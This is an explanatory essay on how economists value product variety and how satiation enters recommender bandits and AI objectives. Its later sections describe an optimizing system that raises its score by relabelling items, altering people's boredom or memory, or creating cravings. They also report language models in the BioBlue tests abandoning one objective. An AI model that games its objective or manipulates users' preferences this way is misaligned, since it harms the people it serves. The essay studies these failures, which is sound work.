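Suppose curry takes 10% of lunch spending after it arrives, no other price changes, and σ is 3. Then λ₀ is 1 and λ₁ is 0.9, so the correction is 0.9^(1/2), or 0.949, and the cost of living at the canteen falls by 5.1%. Without curry, the diners would need 5.4% more money to be as well off. If the canteen had dropped a salad with 4% of spending at the same time, λ₀ would be 0.96 and the 5.4% would shrink to 3.3%.

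The correction is based on spending rather than a count of products, so an unpopular new dish adds very little. Some kinds of relabelling also leave it unchanged. If the canteen replaces one soup with two identical soups under new names, the share of spending on the new names equals the share on the old one, and the correction shows no gain. But if the canteen keeps the old name and sells half the soup under a new one, the correction counts the renamed half as a new dish.

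Economists estimate σ from how spending changes when prices change. Under CES preferences, the logarithm of a product's share of spending equals a constant for that product, plus (1 − σ) times the logarithm of its price, minus a term that is the same for every product. Taking changes over time removes the constant, and subtracting the change for a reference product removes the common term. This leaves an equation relating changes in relative spending to changes in relative prices, with σ as the only unknown. Economists still have to allow for errors in the data and for the possibility that a surge in demand pushed up the price.

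### Thirty years of American imports

Feenstra applied his method to eight goods, and Broda and Weinstein extended it to nearly all American imports from 1972 to 2001, using the most detailed customs categories available. They defined a variety as one category of good from one country, such as French red wine, and estimated almost 30,000 elasticities. They also modified Feenstra's procedure, which had often produced elasticities that were imaginary numbers.

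In their 2004 working paper, Broda and Weinstein estimated that the number of imported varieties had quadrupled. The new varieties lowered import prices by 1.2% a year relative to the official index, or about 28% over the whole period. Imports made up roughly a tenth of the economy, so they valued the extra variety at 2.8% of national income. The 2006 published version revised the increase in varieties to a factor of three and the gain to 2.6%. This is the total gain over three decades, meaning that by 2001 Americans would have given up about 2.6% of a year's income to keep the new varieties.

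The result depends heavily on σ, as a simpler calculation for other countries shows. In *Variety Growth and World Welfare*, Broda and Weinstein counted the countries that supplied each type of good in 1972 and 1997, and treated all suppliers as equally important. On average, the United States imported each type of good from 31 countries in 1972 and 43 in 1997, while China's average rose from 5 to 21.

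| Country | Gain in real income at σ = 2 | Gain at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Sweden | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| China | 26.9% | 7.5% |
| Mexico | 32.2% | 9.3% |

Broda and Weinstein chose σ = 2 because it reproduced their detailed estimate for the United States, although other studies usually find higher values. Counting suppliers also exaggerates the gains when new suppliers sell very little. Using Feenstra's spending shares instead of supplier counts gave substantially lower gains, though they were still above 6% of income for several countries.

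Even the detailed estimate covers only part of the effect on American shoppers. If a French vineyard starts exporting a new red wine, the customs data show no new variety. On the other hand, foreign products may drive domestic ones off the market. Ardelean lets the domestic supply of varieties respond to trade and finds that countries good at making differentiated products import fewer foreign varieties and gain less from them.

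Ardelean's low estimate of love of variety also implies that earlier studies overstated the gains from trade liberalisation. If the 42% reduction applied to every American import and all varieties were alike, the 2.6% would fall to about 1.5%.

### The unseen part of the demand curve

Feenstra's formula uses what people buy at today's price to infer what they would have spent at much higher prices. With a constant elasticity of 3, doubling the price of curry would leave diners with a quarter of their original surplus.

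Hausman's more conservative method replaces the demand curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the current price. If the true curve bows towards the origin, the straight line gives a lower limit for the gain. Diewert and Feenstra compare the two methods for a new product that accounts for 10% of spending. The last column follows from their formula for the slope.

| σ | Gain with CES | Gain with a straight line | Price rise that would end sales on the straight line |
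|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 2.78% | 56% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.85% | 37% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.11% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.56% | 11% |

Both methods use the same spending and the same response to a small price change, yet the CES gain is always more than twice as large. At σ = 3, the straight-line demand curve implies that every diner would abandon curry if it cost 37% more, while the CES function implies that a few would buy it at any price. Actual demand probably lies somewhere in between, but ordinary price changes provide little evidence of where.

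Diewert and Feenstra also tried a more flexible function on sales of 19 frozen orange juices at one supermarket near Chicago, grouped into 39 four-week periods. Two of the juices first appeared in the ninth period. With CES preferences and an estimated σ of 7.4, their arrival was worth 0.73% of spending on frozen juice. With a quadratic function, which lets some pairs of juices be closer substitutes than others, it was worth 0.13%.

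The shape of the demand curve explains part of this gap. At σ = 7.4, a constant-elasticity curve gives 2.3 times the surplus of a straight line with the same slope. The quadratic function's curve lies between the two and has finite reservation prices, which ranged from $1.37 to $2.27 for the two missing juices.

The rest of the gap comes from the slope itself. The CES function has one σ for all 19 juices, which implies that the new ones are about as distinctive as the others. The quadratic function allows each juice its own elasticity. With it, estimated demand for the new juices was at least twice as elastic, which suggests that shoppers already had good substitutes for them.

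The quadratic estimate also has problems. Diewert and Feenstra had to estimate 111 parameters from 680 observations, and the fitted function predicted the prices of some juices very badly. In an earlier version of the calculation, the changes in availability seemed to make shoppers slightly worse off overall. That version compared prices only for juices on sale in both periods, which is valid with CES preferences but not with quadratic ones.

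The final method estimates how well off shoppers would be if they gave up the new juices and bought proportionally more of everything else. Since they could probably do better by adjusting their purchases differently, 0.13% is an upper limit on the gain under the fitted function. The quadratic result therefore suggests that the CES gain is too high, but we can't infer from one shop's juice sales how much too high it is elsewhere.

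In a larger study in 2017, Feenstra and David Weinstein used a translog system to estimate the gains from new American imports. Diewert and Feenstra report that these gains were about half those that Broda and Weinstein had found with CES preferences, the same ratio as in the earlier translog example.

Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2017) report in *A New Empirical Method for Valuing Product Variety*, however, that the total gains from trade were similar in the two studies once Feenstra and Weinstein had included the effects of stronger competition and the exit of domestic firms. An accurate estimate of the total gain from trade can therefore misstate the gain from variety.

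### Books and shoes online

The shape of demand matters even more when the estimated elasticity is close to 1. In 2003 Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu (Jeffrey) Hu and Michael Smith estimated that consumers gained between $731 million and $1.03 billion in 2000 from buying books online that ordinary shops didn't stock. This was several times the benefit from lower online prices.

They assumed a constant elasticity, σ, which they estimated at between 1.56 and 1.79. Consumer surplus is then sales divided by σ − 1, so it exceeds the total spent on these books. A straight-line demand curve with the same slope would give a surplus of only about $160 million to $185 million. That estimate may be much too low, because some readers surely would pay far more than the cover price for an obscure book they need. But the larger estimate comes mostly from what the formula assumes about those readers.

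The gain also depends on what local shops already sell. Quan and Williams (2018), in *Product Variety, Across-Market Demand Heterogeneity, and the Value of Online Retail*, studied an online shoe retailer and allowed tastes to vary by location. Suppose 90% of people in one town prefer curry, 90% of people in another town of the same size prefer soup, and each town's only canteen serves the local favourite. Only a tenth of diners can't get their favourite, but an economist who looked only at combined sales would assume that each town was evenly split and conclude that half can't. Quan and Williams found that accounting for local tastes reduced the estimated gain from online variety by about 30%.

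### Measuring how demand moves

Kroft and colleagues infer the value of variety from how many people buy, rather than from σ. If people value a longer menu, more of them should buy from it at the same prices. An economist can express the value of variety in money by comparing this increase with the effect of a price cut.

The data cover sales at 8,653 American grocery stores between 2006 and 2014, in 198 product groups such as olive oil and breakfast bars. Stores in the same chain usually charge similar prices, so prices at a chain's other stores predict a store's own prices. Those other prices should also be unrelated to demand peculiar to that store. The calculation compares differences between chains, whose product ranges also differ, with changes over time at the same store, where the range hardly changes.

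1. Where a chain's price for a product group is 1% higher, its stores sell 1.88% less and stock 0.69% fewer products in that group.
2. When the price at a store rises by 1% from one quarter to another, sales fall by only 1.03%, and the number of products by 0.11%.
3. With a fixed range, a price rise of about 1.82% would therefore be needed to reduce sales by 1.88%. The price was only 1% higher, so the smaller range had the same effect as another 0.82%.
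4. Dividing 0.82 by 0.69 gives about 1.2. A 1% larger range is worth as much to shoppers as a 1.2% price cut.

Shoppers may respond more strongly to lasting price differences for reasons other than variety, such as the time it takes to change their habits. Steps 1 to 4 would count this stronger response as part of the value of variety. Kroft and colleagues therefore made another estimate that also used the product range at a chain's other stores to predict the product range at each store. This gave values between 0.7 and 0.8, so their estimates run from 0.7 to 1.2 overall.

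Both methods assume parallel demand, meaning that a change in variety alters every buyer's willingness to pay by the same amount. Sales figures show only how the change affects people who are close to not buying. Suppose the canteen shortens its menu, and the least keen diners would now pay 20p less for lunch, while the keenest still have their favourites and would pay only 5p less. Both methods would overstate the loss by putting it at 20p for everyone. They would understate it if the canteen dropped a dish that its keenest diners loved. Kroft and colleagues argue that many standard models of choice nearly satisfy the assumption, but their data can't confirm it.

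The size of the estimates is also hard to explain. In the version that gave values of 0.7 to 0.8, removing 1% of the products in a group reduced a store's sales of that group by between 0.8% and 1%. If the removed products sold about as well as the others, nearly everyone who had bought them must have bought no replacement from the group at that store. The value of 1.2 implies that even more buyers left. Kroft and colleagues suggest that losing buyers in this way would give a value of about 2, but with their price elasticity it should give about 1.

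Some shoppers may have gone to another shop, in which case the estimates describe the value of variety at one store while its competitors' ranges stay the same. Higher sales may also lead to more variety. A chain whose customers use a lot of olive oil has a reason to stock more kinds of it in all its stores, which would make variety seem to increase sales.

### A much smaller estimate

The same researchers later reached a very different figure with similar sales data. *Efficiency and Incidence of Taxation with Free Entry and Love-of-Variety Preferences* (Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues, 2021) compared grocery stores in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Sales taxes differ between states, and each state exempts some products. Higher taxes reduced both sales and the number of products on offer, but the effect on the number of products was about a third as large.

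Kroft and colleagues used these responses to estimate the value of variety at 0.133. Losing 10% of the products would reduce the average shopper's willingness to pay by 1.3%, compared with 7% to 12% in the earlier paper. They still assumed parallel demand. CES preferences would have implied a value of 0.818, about six times as high.

Even with this small value, they concluded that the stores offered too little variety. The incentive to add too many products by taking rivals' sales was less than half as large as the benefit shoppers got from the extra variety. Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2024) describe the application as a "proof of concept" in the published version of the paper, and they add in the abstract that the estimated welfare cost of a tax is sensitive to the love of variety.

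More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Gouel and Jean wrote in 2021 that they knew of no reliable estimates of love of variety. The 2026 estimates by Bajo and colleagues are mostly above the CES value. So findings differ on whether the CES formula overvalues or undervalues variety, and by how much.

For the canteen with 100 units of resources, where each dish takes 1 unit to set up, the best menu depends largely on which estimate is used. The table uses each estimate as the separate exponent q.

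| Source of the estimate | q | Best number of dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Kroft and colleagues, taxes at state borders | 0.133 | 12 |
| Ardelean's reduction applied to σ = 5 | 0.145 | 13 |
| CES function with σ = 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Bajo and colleagues, inputs bought by firms | 0.51 to 0.63 | 34 to 39 |
| Kroft and colleagues, grocery chains | 0.68 to 1.19 | 41 to 54 |

A canteen that cooked 54 dishes would provide 36% less utility than it could have if the lowest estimate were right, and one that cooked 12 would provide 68% less if the highest were right. None of the estimates is based on people's lunch choices, so a manager has little reason to prefer one row to another.

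The canteen could make its own estimate by changing the length of the menu in randomly chosen weeks and all the prices in other weeks. Suppose going from 20 dishes to 22 raises total sales by 3%, and a 1% price cut raises them by 1.5%. The two extra dishes then attract as many diners as a 2% price cut. Since the menu is 10% longer, q is about 0.2, and the best menu has about 17 dishes. This estimate also relies on parallel demand, and it would be safer for deciding between 17 and 20 dishes than for deciding whether to offer 200.

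## Giving a variety-loving objective to an optimizing system

A canteen manager who plans a menu with a formula can ignore the formula when the result looks silly. Flaws in the formula matter more when a computer system picks each diner's lunch, because the system will usually choose whatever scores highest. Recommender systems already choose songs, videos and products for people, and some researchers have designed systems that take satiation into account.

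### Rebounding bandits

Computer scientists often model repeated recommendation as a multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the system picks one option, called an arm, and receives a reward, such as a user's rating. It has to divide its rounds between learning about the arms and using the best one it has found. In the standard version an arm's average reward never changes, so picking the arm with the highest average every time gives the highest expected reward.

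Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let rewards fall with repetition and recover with rest. If an arm has a base reward b and a satiation level s, picking it gives

b − λs.

An arm's satiation level s becomes γ(s + 1) in the next round if the system picks the arm and γs if it does not, plus random noise in both cases. This model is close to Baucells and Sarin's, except that enjoyment falls in a straight line as satiation rises.

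Suppose soup has a base reward of 10, λ is 3 and γ is 0.5. Without noise, a diner who has soup every day gets rewards of 10, 8.5, 7.75 and about 7.4 on the first four days, and the reward keeps falling toward 7.

A greedy system, which picks the arm with the highest reward in the current round, is optimal if all the arms have the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. It picks each arm once and then repeats the same order, because the arm it has rested longest always has the highest reward. Whenever the system picks an arm in two rounds, the earlier pick lowers the later reward by λγᵈ, where d is the number of rounds between them. The best plan therefore keeps repeats far apart, and the system can follow it without the values of λ or γ.

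If the arms differ, a greedy system can choose the best one too often. Suppose fresh soup is worth 8.875 and fresh curry 8, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. In a four-day plan, the greedy system serves soup on the first three days. On the fourth, the two dishes are equally good, so either choice gives a total of 33.375. Serving soup twice, then curry, then soup again gives 33.75, because the day without soup partly restores its value.

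The loss here is only about 1%, but it can be much larger under other assumptions. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one arm is worth 1 after a rest but almost nothing when repeated, and the other is always worth nothing. A greedy system repeats the first arm forever. If a repeat is worth 0.01, that system earns about 2 in 100 rounds, while alternating between the arms earns 50.

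### Learning how quickly people tire

A real system wouldn't know the satiation rates in advance. Leqi and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan, which has three stages.

1. **Explore.** The system picks each arm many times in a row. If there are T rounds in total, this stage takes roughly T^(2/3) of them.
2. **Estimate.** An arm's first reward reveals b, because the user isn't yet satiated. The system then measures how far each later reward falls below the first. Apart from noise, each of these drops equals γ times the previous drop, plus λγ, so fitting a straight line gives both parameters.
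3. **Plan.** The system works out the best sequence for the next w rounds, follows it, and then plans the next w.

In the soup example, the drops are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each drop after the first is half the previous one plus 1.5, so γ is 0.5 and λ is 1.5/0.5, or 3.

Planning a few rounds at a time makes the calculation much easier. In a simulation with five arms and 30 rounds, finding the best plan for all the rounds took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 rounds at a time took less than two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

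Leqi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total loss over T rounds, compared with a planner who knows the parameters, grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) · log T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as T grows, and simulations with 60 to 400 rounds agreed with this. The comparison is generous to the algorithm, because at the start of each block of w rounds the planner takes over a user in whatever state the algorithm has left them. If the algorithm has just made a diner tired of soup, the planner also has to start with a diner who is tired of soup.

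The exploration stage could also be unpleasant. A diner who will eat 1,000 lunches from a menu of five dishes would have to eat each dish for about 20 consecutive days. Leqi and colleagues discuss exploring in a cycle instead, which would be easier on the diner. Their model also treats the arms as unrelated, so eating at one pizzeria doesn't reduce the appeal of another. McAlister's stocks of attributes would be one way to fix this.

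### Fifty comics in half an hour

Simulated users behave exactly as the model assumes, but real people may not. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's preferences stay fixed while a system makes recommendations. They analysed answers from 316 crowdworkers in the United States who passed attention checks. Each person read 50 comics and rated each from 1 to 9.

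In the main comparison, 40 people read comics from five series in rotation, and 38 read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups saw the same comics. If preferences were fixed, the average ratings should have been about the same. Average ratings were higher with rotation, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
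|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Conservative political | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Liberal political | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

Across the whole group, the difference was statistically significant for the family series and both political series. But daily readers seemed to prefer repetition, while less frequent readers seemed to prefer rotation. For the office comics these opposite effects almost cancelled out, so a system that used only the average would have detected no effect of order.

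The split between readers is weaker evidence than it appears. There were only 33 daily readers, and each rated all five series, so a few generous raters in one group could have pushed all five differences in the same direction. Tiredness with comics in general, as well as satiation, may also have contributed to the overall result, because the repeated sequence put all the comics from one series at the end of a half-hour task.

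Other participants chose their own comics or received recommendations from standard bandit algorithms. Average ratings were 6.0 for the repeated sequence, 6.3 for the rotation and 6.4 for people who chose for themselves. The highest average, 6.5, came from an algorithm that tried every series and then showed only the one the person had rated best. Leqi and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and ratings varied much more within groups than between them. The results suggest that, at least over half an hour, finding someone's favourite can matter as much as avoiding repetition.

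### Dividing 100 units

Different formulas can lead a system to very different decisions. Suppose it has 100 units of someone's leisure to divide among concerts, films, hikes and crosswords, which all cost the same. The person weights them 10, 9, 9 and 2.

A plain weighted sum gives all 100 units to concerts, because moving a unit from concerts to films always loses one point. With a weighted CES function, the system maximises

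(10·x₁^ρ + 9·x₂^ρ + 9·x₃^ρ + 2·x₄^ρ)^(1/ρ).

By the same reasoning as for soup and curry, each activity's share is then proportional to its weight raised to the power σ, so concerts get (10/9)^σ times as much as films. The weighted sum of the logarithms of the quantities gives the limiting case σ = 1.

| Formula | Concerts | Films | Hikes | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
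| CES, σ = 20 | 80% | 10% | 10% | almost none |
| CES, σ = 5 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 0.01% |
| CES, σ = 2 | 38% | 30% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Weighted logarithms | 33% | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| Satiation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The satiation row uses the Baucells–Sarin model with one activity a day, square-root utility and γ = 0.5. Rotating concerts, films and hikes gives an average utility of 6.5 a day, compared with 4.1 for daily concerts and 5.8 for a rotation that also includes crosswords.

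A taste for variety doesn't guarantee a place for everything a person likes. At σ = 5, the system gives crosswords about a seven-thousandth of the person's leisure time. If the person would mind losing crosswords altogether, the formula needs a minimum time for them or a lower σ.

Curvature also limits the damage from errors in the weights. Suppose the system wrongly gives films a weight of 10.1. The weighted sum then moves all 100 units from concerts to films, while the CES function with σ = 5 raises the share of films from 27% to 40%. This is a reason to avoid a weighted sum for someone whose tastes are hard to measure, even if they care little about variety.

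### Ten names for one concert

The CES function treats each item on its designer's list as a separate variety, so a system that controls the list can raise its score without changing anything the person experiences. If all 100 units go to concerts and σ is 5, dividing them equally among ten names for concerts raises the score by 78%, because 10^(1/4) is about 1.78.

Relabelling can also reduce real variety. If concerts are listed under ten names and the other activities under one each, the system's best allocation gives concerts 89% of the leisure instead of 46%. Its score is 50% higher than the best score without relabelling. But when concerts are counted as a single activity, the new allocation scores 9% lower than the original one.

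Formulas in which love of variety diminishes are harder to exploit this way. Suppose a canteen lists each of its 20 dishes under ten names. The CES score again rises by 78% at σ = 5. With a separate exponent of 0.133, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the score rises by 36%, and with the earlier translog example it rises by 12%.

A designer could instead group similar items and treat those in each group as close substitutes. If the elasticity between different names for a concert is 50, listing ten of them adds only 5%. Somebody still has to decide which items belong together, and that is difficult when a system can create its own items. A music generator could produce thousands of songs that differ in ways no listener would notice.

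Satiation models have the same weakness if they keep a separate satiation level for each name. In the square-root example, a diner who has soup every day gets 41% of its fresh value. If the system gives the soup a new name each day, the formula gives every portion its full fresh value. Relabelling wouldn't help a system that relied on diners' honest ratings, because the soup would still taste the same.

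### Higher scores without more novelty

Laforgue and colleagues motivate their model by saying that people like some unpredictability and may quickly get bored with a fixed policy. In the model, though, repeating a fixed cycle of actions can come close to the best possible score. They prove that with K actions, or "arms", and rewards between 0 and 1, some cycle of length d falls short of the best average reward by at most (K + 2)/d per round. With four activities and a 60-day cycle, the shortfall is at most 0.1 a day. Finding the best cycle can be very hard, but once the system has one, it can repeat it forever. An arm's reward depends only on when the system last switched to or from it, so rewarding novelty or surprise would require a separate term.

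A system could also raise its score by changing how quickly people recover from satiation. In the leisure example, the best rotation is worth 6.5 a day, but daily concerts would be worth 10 if the system could remove all satiation overnight. The system might reduce satiation harmlessly, by leaving longer gaps between concerts, or disturbingly, by making the person forget the last one, and the formula does not distinguish between the two methods.

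*Against Against Boredom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to removing people's boredom because this would improve their feelings at the expense of their well-being. It argues that we could fill the world with interesting things instead. One way to build this into an objective is to score every plan using the person's original satiation rates, so that changing those rates doesn't raise the score. But the objective would then also give no credit for changes the person wanted, such as learning to enjoy a piece of music more on each hearing.

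Habits create a similar problem because they can make people willing to pay more for something they enjoy less. A system that maximised willingness to pay could therefore score well on its objective by creating cravings.

As the canteen example showed, an objective based on a population's total consumption can reach its best score while nobody's own life is varied. If the objective scores each person separately, everyone can end up with the same varied life. *Utopic Nightmares* imagines a society that optimises genes and upbringing until every person is identical. A designer who values differences between people for their own sake has to include them in the objective separately, because no measure of variety within one life will detect their loss.

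### An optimizer that never gets bored

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that boredom is an important part of human values and that an AI wouldn't necessarily share it. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, we want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game over and over, but not with breathing or thinking. We also don't want the game to count as new just because the shade of its pixels has changed. A formula that counted each shade as a new variety would make the relabelling mistake.

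Yudkowsky starts from the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. An AI with a fixed goal would spend some resources looking for the best way to achieve it. As searching became less useful, the AI would search less and keep using the best method it had found. If its goal included everything humans value except boredom, it might find the most exciting possible experience and give it to everyone repeatedly. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue more broadly that value is fragile, and that leaving out one component of human values could lose most of what makes the future worth having.

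Critics replied that boredom is useful for almost any goal, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing can get stuck. They argued that a capable AI would therefore explore anyway, and that some kinds of random search are mathematically efficient. This is true where the world keeps changing or much remains unknown, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about what happens after the search. In a standard bandit with fixed rewards, exploration eventually stops being useful, and the best policy is to repeat one arm. In a rebounding bandit, the best policy is to keep switching even when all the rewards are known, but only because the designers put satiation into the reward.

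Other readers doubted that everyone wants as much novelty as Yudkowsky does. Some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times, though a defender of his view might say that they keep noticing new details. Another reader pointed out that interest can return with time, so someone might enjoy strawberries every six months indefinitely. If all boredom worked that way, rotating through a long list of experiences would be enough to prevent it, but Yudkowsky had in mind a steady supply of experiences that teach people something new.

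If an optimizer ignored variety, the resulting loss to the future would depend on the formula that describes people's tastes. The table compares repeating one experience with the best varied alternative.

| People's actual preferences | Available experiences | Value lost by repeating one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CES, σ = 20 | the four leisure activities | 1% |
| Weighted CES, σ = 5 | the four leisure activities | 18% |
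| Weighted CES, σ = 2 | the four leisure activities | 62% |
| CES, σ = 5 | a million equally good ones | 97% |
| Baucells–Sarin satiation, γ = 0.5 | an endless supply of equally good ones | 59% |

Under Puig's formula, the loss would approach 100% as the repeated experience lost all its value. So the claim that leaving out boredom could ruin the future is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a taste for variety alone. The 97% figure also relies on love of variety never diminishing, which is the least believable feature of the CES function.

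### Language models that repeat themselves

A milder version of this problem can occur when developers train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more common. If each answer is scored separately, the average reward is a weighted sum of the scores, and a model can maximise it by always giving the single highest-scoring answer.

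*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this "distribution collapse" and distinguishes it from poor exploration and from a badly chosen reward. Even a reward that scores every individual answer perfectly could lead to collapse. Ordinary quality checks may miss the problem because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the remaining answers are good on the measures used in training. The loss shows up only when someone measures diversity across many answers, which most standard training doesn't do.

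Developers often add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model's mix of answers. Suppose four answers have rewards of 10, 9, 9 and 2, the original model gives them equally often, and the penalty has a strength of 1. The best mix is then 58%, 21%, 21% and 0.02%, which follows the same formula as the logit model of consumer choice. But the penalty pulls the mix toward the original, so if the original model rarely gave one of the good answers, the penalty would tend to keep that answer rare.

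### Testing language models on diminishing returns

A language model can also receive an objective as an instruction. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether models would keep a balance when the rewards favoured it. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each test.

In one test, the model could collect up to 10 units at each step and divide them between two objectives. It received a reward after each choice and could see the totals so far. The model was told that each additional unit for an objective would earn less reward than the one before. The best strategy was to keep the totals about equal.

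Both models sometimes abandoned one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly for the first few steps, then increasingly favoured objective A. From step 11 it gave A all 10 units. A's total went from 110 to 1,076 over the run, and B's from 120 to 154.

Suppose the value of each total is its logarithm. Such a run would then achieve about 75% of the possible improvement, even though it almost completely neglected one objective. A system can therefore score fairly well while failing to do what its designer wanted.

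Some runs included a sentence telling the model that balancing the totals was beneficial. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that this hint notably improved performance but did not prevent all failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with an even split and was giving everything to B by step 6. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between splits of 5–5 and 6–4 and finished with totals of 659 and 571.

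Another test resembled McAlister's model of ideal stocks. The two language models had to keep levels near a target of 100 despite random changes. Both usually succeeded with one level but had trouble with two. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption for one objective, eventually to 325 units in a step, and finished 10,978 above the target. The rewards penalised this, so the model wasn't exploiting a loophole in the formula.

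Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected extracts and give no overall failure rates, so we can't tell how common these problems were. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging the runs would have hidden the failures. A model that gives everything to A in one run and everything to B in another looks balanced on average. This is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

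Both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The tests show that a language model can understand an instruction to balance its objectives, follow it for a while and then stop, but not how often current models would do so.

The cause is also uncertain. The researchers hypothesize that training with rewards that were added together taught the models to treat objectives as perfect substitutes, which makes it reasonable to pursue only one. They suggest training with diminishing returns instead, and plan a test with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes. Another hypothesis is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent choices. If so, a better formula might not help much, because the models would still drift away from it during a long task.
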